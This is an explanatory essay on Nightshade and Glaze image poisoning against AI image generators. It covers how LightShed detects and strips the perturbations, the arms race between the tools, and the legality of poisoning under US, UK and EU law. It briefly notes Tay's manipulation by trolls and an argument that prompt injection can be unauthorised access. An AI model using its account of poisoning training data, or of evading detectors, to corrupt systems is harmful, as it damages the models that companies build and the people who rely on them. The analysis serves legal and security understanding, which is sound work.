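*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, August 2025) presents a method for detecting images altered by Nightshade and removing the alterations. In the paper's tests, the method detected 99.98% of the altered images and wrongly flagged no clean ones. It also worked on Glaze and similar tools.

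Because Nightshade is available, LightShed's developers could use it to make poisoned examples. They then trained their own model on clean and poisoned versions of the same images. Nightshade changes each picture differently, but as Foerster explained to Fast Company Middle East in *Can artists really stop AI from stealing their work?*, "it's still the same process that is applied". The model learned to ignore what a picture shows and bring out the regular pattern that Nightshade adds. LightShed then subtracts its estimate of the hidden change from the picture.

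Keeping the source code closed could not stop researchers from training a detector, because they needed only the finished program and some ordinary pictures. The problem is hard to avoid, since Nightshade needs many users to have any effect. Its makers therefore have to give it away, and any developer can then use it to produce as many training examples for a detector as they like.

A filter that catches 99.98% of poisoned images would miss two or three out of 12,000 dog pictures treated with Nightshade. To get 12,000 past it, artists would have to post 60 million. The filter may catch fewer in practice, since websites resize and recompress pictures, though that could also weaken the poison. Martin and colleagues, who ran LightShed with its original settings, also found that Glaze and Nightshade leave marks that are consistently detectable even where people can hardly see them.

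Nightshade's makers could change the pattern, but LightShed's developers think the changes to an image would have to be much more random to evade such a detector, which could make the picture unrecognisable to people. Foerster said her team had considered how to build a stronger poison but couldn't guarantee that nobody would break it another way.

Artists also have a disadvantage in timing. Souly and colleagues observe that the attacker chooses the poisoned samples first, and the defender can then inspect the data and the trained model. If an artist shaded and posted a picture in 2024, a company can examine its copy with any detector that exists in 2026. A better version of Nightshade would protect only pictures that artists post or replace after its release. Shan and colleagues had already named future-proofing as an inherent challenge for such tools in the Glaze paper.

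Glaze is one example of such a race. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024), from Tramèr's group, describes ways to copy a style despite the cloak, including one that adds noise to a picture and then enlarges it with an image generator. When the Chicago group released Glaze 2.0, Tramèr's group repeated some of the experiments with one cartoonist's work and found that it protected no better, although its marks were more visible. The Chicago group responded with version 2.1. *GLEAN* (2024), a paper on another removal method, reports that the group described this version as more resistant to such attacks.

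Nightshade has had no comparable update. Its last release came out more than a year before LightShed's presentation. Philip Rieger, one of LightShed's developers, said his team had told the tools' makers about the weaknesses. In November 2026, Glaze's home page, *Protecting Artists from Generative AI*, still advertised Glaze 2.2 and the changes in 2.1, but did not mention LightShed or a new Nightshade.

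### Throwing a picture out or cleaning it

LightShed also affects Shan's argument that artists win, in a sense, when companies filter out shaded pictures. The argument holds only if the company discards the picture. If the company cleans the picture and trains on it, the artist gains nothing. The company has used the work without paying and kept its model intact, despite finding a clear sign that the artist objected.

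Whether a company discards or repairs shaded images probably depends on the picture. A developer loses almost nothing by discarding 12,000 shaded images of dogs from a set with 600,000 clean ones, so it may not bother to repair them. A distinctive body of work by a sought-after illustrator is harder to replace, so the developer would be more tempted to repair it. Nightshade may therefore work best as an opt-out for pictures that companies hardly need.

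There is no public evidence that any company cleans shaded pictures in this way. The LightShed project page offers the code only for research and by email request. That slows casual misuse, but a company with its own machine-learning staff could build something similar from the published method.

### False security

LightShed's developers present their work as a warning to artists. TU Darmstadt's *LightShed Presented at USENIX Security ’25* (2025) describes Glaze and Nightshade as giving a "false sense of protection", and Rieger said that people "shouldn't trust blindly to these tools". Brown Political Review raised the same worry earlier. Few artists follow machine-learning research, and some who would otherwise have kept their work offline may post it because they think a tool makes it safe.

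If someone breaks Nightshade, an artist who would have posted anyway has only wasted some computing time and perhaps left a few visible marks on the picture. Someone like Beverly, who started posting again because she trusted such tools, is in more danger. Once a scraper has copied a picture, deleting the original doesn't remove the copy, and the artist can't strengthen the poison in it.

Nightshade's makers are only partly responsible for this, since they advise artists at risk of mimicry to use Glaze as well. But LightShed also works against Glaze, so following that advice no longer solves the problem. Many artists can't realistically stay offline, because they need people to find their work. Even a robots.txt file that blocks scrapers can also block search engines, according to Fast Company Middle East.

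## Whether poisoning one's own images is legal

No lawsuit or prosecution over Nightshade appears to have become public by December 2026, so there is no judgment on whether using it is lawful. Any answer has to rely on statutes aimed at hackers, scholarship on similar problems, and inference. Suppose an illustrator applies Nightshade to a picture of a dog and posts it on her own website. A company's scraping software copies the picture into a training set, and the company trains an image generator on that set. The illustrator may alter her own picture as she likes, so any legal trouble would come from the effect on the company's model.

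### The damage provision of the CFAA

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main United States federal law against hacking, and section 1030(a)(5)(A) is the part that best fits poisoning. It applies to anyone who knowingly causes the "transmission" of information, code, a command or a program, and who by doing so "intentionally causes damage without authorization" to a protected computer.

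Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020), in *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, concluded that poisoning is a "prima facie violation" of this provision, meaning that the facts would establish a violation unless the defendant could answer them. But they assumed that the attacker was a legitimate user of a paid online service who had accepted its terms of use and fed it misleading input, which the service then learned from. Their example was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that trolls taught to post racist comments within a day of its release. The illustrator hasn't sent the company anything or agreed to any terms, so the paper's conclusion doesn't automatically apply to her.

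The company's machines would almost certainly be protected computers, because the definition covers any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce. The other elements are harder to prove.

A picture is clearly "information", but it is less clear that the illustrator caused its transmission. Siva Kumar and colleagues note that courts have applied "transmission" to physical media such as USB sticks as well as the internet. The crawler, though, requested the file, and her web server sent it, as it would have for any visitor. A prosecutor could reply that malicious software on a web page is also sent only when someone visits, and that she posted the picture expecting crawlers to collect it. That might be enough for this element, but the comparison is imperfect because malicious software can start working when it arrives, whereas the picture does nothing until the company trains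 on it.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act defines damage as harm to the "integrity or availability" of software, data or a computer system. A generator that draws cats when people ask for dogs has arguably lost some integrity, and Siva Kumar and colleagues thought poisoning "very likely" met the definition. It would be much harder to prove that the illustrator caused the damage. One poisoned picture changes almost nothing, and the company makes several decisions between her upload and any fault in the model. Prosecutors could avoid part of this problem by charging an attempt or a conspiracy, which the Act also punishes. But conspiracy requires an agreement, and strangers who download the same free program haven't made one. A group that plans together which word to poison would be more exposed to that charge.

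The damage must also be intentional. The Ninth Circuit's *15.27 Intentional Damage to a Protected Computer* (2019), a model jury instruction for federal courts in California and other western states, requires the government to prove intent beyond a reasonable doubt. The illustrator could argue that she hoped no company would take the picture, and that damage would follow only if one did. That defense may fail, because in Holloway v. United States (1999), a carjacking case, the Supreme Court held that a robber who is prepared to hurt the driver only if necessary still has the intent to hurt. An artist who writes online that she wants to wreck Midjourney also gives a prosecutor much better evidence of intent than one who writes that companies should ask first.

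Her best argument is probably that the company authorised whatever it got, because it chose her site and took the images itself. The customer in the 2020 paper, by contrast, breaks rules that the service has set for its users. But this provision asks whether the damage was authorised, and a company that wants a picture of a dog doesn't agree to a corrupted model by taking one. A court could rule either way. The illustrator's position would be stronger if her robots.txt file disallowed AI crawlers, because the company would then be complaining about an image she had asked it not to take.

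Intentional damage carries up to ten years in prison if it causes at least $5,000 of loss in a year or one of several other harms listed in the statute, and usually up to one year otherwise. A company could also sue, normally if its losses reach the same $5,000 threshold, including the cost of investigating and repairing the model.

The Act separately covers extortion, including threats to damage a computer and demands for money over damage that someone caused in order to extort it. A notice on the illustrator's site that some pictures are shaded and that clean copies are for sale looks more like a warning than extortion. It would be much riskier to email a company that had already trained on her work and offer to identify the poisoned pictures for a fee.

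### Van Buren and the access provision

The CFAA's access provision, section 1030(a)(2), covers people who get into a computer, or part of one, without permission and obtain information from it. It doesn't seem to apply to the illustrator, because she never enters the company's computers.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act matters more for the customer in the 2020 paper. At that time, federal appeals courts disagreed about whether someone with permission to use a computer could violate the Act by using it for a forbidden purpose. Four courts said yes and three said no. Under the broader reading, a customer who poisoned a service in breach of its terms might have committed a federal crime through that breach alone.

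The Supreme Court chose the narrower view in Van Buren v. United States in June 2021, by six votes to three. The ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law* reports that the defendant was a Georgia police officer who had run a licence-plate search in exchange for money. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Court held that people who may obtain information for some purposes don't violate the Act by obtaining it for others. The digital-rights group EFF calls this a "gates-up-or-down" approach, since liability depends on whether a person may enter a given part of the computer. The Court did not decide whether a gate must be technical or could be a written policy.

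Siva Kumar and colleagues predicted the narrow ruling in Van Buren, which removes most of the risk they saw for poisoners under the access provision. But the ruling didn't decide what the damage provision means, so their main finding is still arguable.

In *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, Kilovaty (2024) argues that prompt injection, by which he means writing prompts to get around a model's content restrictions, can be unauthorised access. In his view, those restrictions are a gate made of code, and the user gets past it to obtain forbidden information. An illustrator who poisons her own images gets past no restriction and obtains nothing from the model, so his argument would not make her a hacker even if it is right.

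### The Computer Misuse Act

British law is in some ways stricter. Section 3 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* makes it an offence to do an unauthorised act in relation to a computer, knowing that it is unauthorised and intending to impair a program's operation or the reliability of data. Recklessness about causing such impairment is also enough. The prosecution doesn't have to prove that the act caused damage or that the defendant had a particular computer in mind, which would make it easier to prosecute someone who posts a poisoned image for any crawler to collect. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison.

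A prosecutor would have difficulty showing that posting a picture on one's own site is an unauthorised act in relation to the company's computer. But the Act also covers causing an act, and an act is unauthorised if the person responsible for the computer hasn't consented to it. A prosecutor could therefore argue that the illustrator caused the company's machines to take in something the company had never agreed to.

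In *Director of Public Prosecutions v Lennon* (2006), the High Court of Justice considered a similar point about consent. At 16, David Lennon had used a program to send at least half a million emails to a company that had dismissed him. His lawyer argued that mail servers exist to receive emails, so the company had consented to all of them. Mr Justice Jack accepted that the owner of a server normally consents to receiving email, but compared Lennon's emails to rubbish choking a householder's letter box. He suggested asking what the company would have said if Lennon had first requested permission to send them.

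That test works against the illustrator, since no company would agree to train on a picture made to mislead its model. But Lennon sent his emails to the server, whereas the illustrator posted her picture and the company came and took it. The court was also applying an older version of section 3. She could also say that she didn't know the act was unauthorised, because people don't usually need a stranger's permission to post their own work.

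Anyone who distributes the tool in Britain could also be liable under section 3A, which covers people who supply a program believing that others are likely to use it for a section 3 offence. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. Section 3A would apply to Nightshade only if shading pictures for crawlers to find were a section 3 offence.

### What the EU requires of developers

The EU's AI Act addresses data poisoning by putting duties on developers. The European Commission's *Article 15* sets out the rule that high-risk AI systems must have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate their training data. *Recital 76*, an introductory passage reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists data poisoning among cyberattacks and refers to "malicious third parties". A recital does not create an offence, and whether a poisoner has committed a crime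 depends on the law of each member state.

The high-risk rules don't apply yet because an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 delayed them, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses, including hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An ordinary image generator would usually fall into neither group.

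The EU's rules for general-purpose models, which can include large image generators, may be more useful to the illustrator. They have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began in August 2026. Developers must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including rights holders' machine-readable opt-outs. An opt-out can therefore have legal force in the EU, which weakens the argument that companies can ignore such requests without penalty.

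### Terms that the artist never accepted

Siva Kumar and colleagues based their imaginary service's terms on Google's, which forbid users to interfere with or disrupt the service. The illustrator has never accepted such terms. American contract law generally requires some sign of agreement, and a company can't create one just by publishing terms on its website. In Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble (2014), the Ninth Circuit refused to hold even a customer to terms that the bookseller had merely linked on its pages. A developer's terms therefore probably don't bind an artist who has no dealings with the developer. If she opened an account and uploaded shaded pictures through it, her legal position would be much closer to the attacker's in the 2020 paper.

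A notice on an artist's own site forbidding AI training may not bind an AI company, because a contract requires agreement. Many artists, however, post mainly on social networks or portfolio sites, where they have accepted the platform's terms. Those terms may forbid harmful files or let the platform train on what its users post, so posting a picture treated with Nightshade there could breach a contract, while posting it on a personal site would not.

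A company without a contract might still sue for tortious interference, which means wrongfully disrupting someone else's business relationships. Siva Kumar and colleagues mention it as an option under state law, but nobody seems to have brought such a claim against an artist.

### Self-help, booby traps and trespass

Some lawyers and law students describe poisoning as a form of defence. In *Self Defense for Artists in the Age of AI*, a post for a Fordham University law journal, Yacura offers Nightshade as an option for artists who lack the time or money for a long legal battle. The legal writer Jonathan Bick calls AI poisoning a "novel legal self-help technique". But the CFAA has no exception for people who damage a computer to protect their copyright. Its exemption for lawful protective activity covers only law enforcement and intelligence agencies.

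Congress considered a broader exception in 2002, when Representative Howard Berman introduced a bill to shield copyright owners who interfered with piracy on file-sharing networks. The bill never passed. Record companies were planting decoy files on those networks in the early 2000s. These decoys resemble shaded pictures in that the people who downloaded them chose to do so. But the decoys mostly wasted the downloader's time, while shaded pictures can damage the AI models that companies train on them.

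Courts have also limited what owners may do to protect physical property. In Katko v. Briney (1971), an Iowa couple who were tired of break-ins at an empty farmhouse rigged a shotgun to fire when someone opened a bedroom door. It hit Marvin Katko in the leg when he came to steal old bottles and jars. The Iowa Supreme Court upheld his $30,000 award. Owners may not use force likely to kill or seriously injure someone merely to protect property, and they may not use a hidden device to do what they couldn't lawfully do in person.

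Nightshade resembles a booby trap in that it is hidden, and Katko won his case even though he was a thief, so the company's own wrongdoing might not excuse the illustrator. But that ruling was about bodily injury, and a shaded picture injures nobody. A better comparison may be the fictitious streets that some mapmakers add to catch copyists. A rival who copies the map passes the mistake on to customers, yet it would be strange if the rival could sue. This comparison is still slightly too favorable to Nightshade, because a false street is meant to expose copying and does little damage to the copied map.

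*In the Mood to Exclude* (Atkinson, 2025) argues that scrapers who bypass a website's barriers are trespassing. Atkinson wants courts to treat a website as personal property, like a backpack that a stranger may not unzip to copy the poem inside. The claim would be trespass to chattels, wrongful interference with someone's movable property. Courts have mostly required proof that scraping burdened the website's servers, but Atkinson argues that a loss in the site's value should be enough, for example when AI companies divert the visitors who sustain it.

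This is a proposal about how courts should apply existing law, and it would help the illustrator only if the crawler had got past a real barrier. Atkinson thinks blocking by the internet company Cloudflare can be enough of a barrier but a log-in pop-up is not. Even if the company were trespassing, Katko suggests that this wouldn't entitle her to use whatever trap she liked. A company could also use Atkinson's reasoning to claim that, if lost value is enough for trespass, her picture interfered with a valuable model.

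### Unsettled copyright law

American courts haven't settled whether companies break the law when they train on art without permission, though many defenders of poisoning assume they do. In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled on companies' use of books to train language models. In Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge William Alsup held that the training was fair use, an exception that permits some copying without a licence, but that keeping a library of pirated books was not. In Kadrey v. Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, largely because the authors had brought too little evidence of harm to their market. He added that training without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances.

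Both issues are central to a newer suit against Meta by large publishers and the novelist Scott Turow, according to *Major Publishers Challenge AI Training Practices in Landmark Copyright Suit Against Meta* (Batliner, 2026). The piracy argument is little help to the illustrator, because the crawler took the picture from her own site. Evidence that the generator's pictures compete with hers would help her more. Artists' claims can also fail before a court considers fair use. Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now* reports that a California judge dismissed a 2026 claim that Meta had removed copyright information from art used in training, although the artist may amend the claim.

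The outcome of these cases won't settle whether poisoning is legal. If training on the illustrator's picture infringes copyright, she can sue, but the CFAA still doesn't permit her to damage the infringer's computer. If the training is fair use, the company may copy the picture, but she has no general duty to supply one that is good for training. The outcome would probably have more effect on how a judge or jury sees the two sides, and on whether a company dares to sue.

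To win, the company would have to prove that it had copied her picture and trained on it, and her lawyers could demand its training records. Other rights holders would be interested in those records. Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*, for example, reports that a photography company has accused three AI and art companies of using at least 100,000 of its pictures. A prosecutor wouldn't face the same risk, but would probably need the same evidence from the company.
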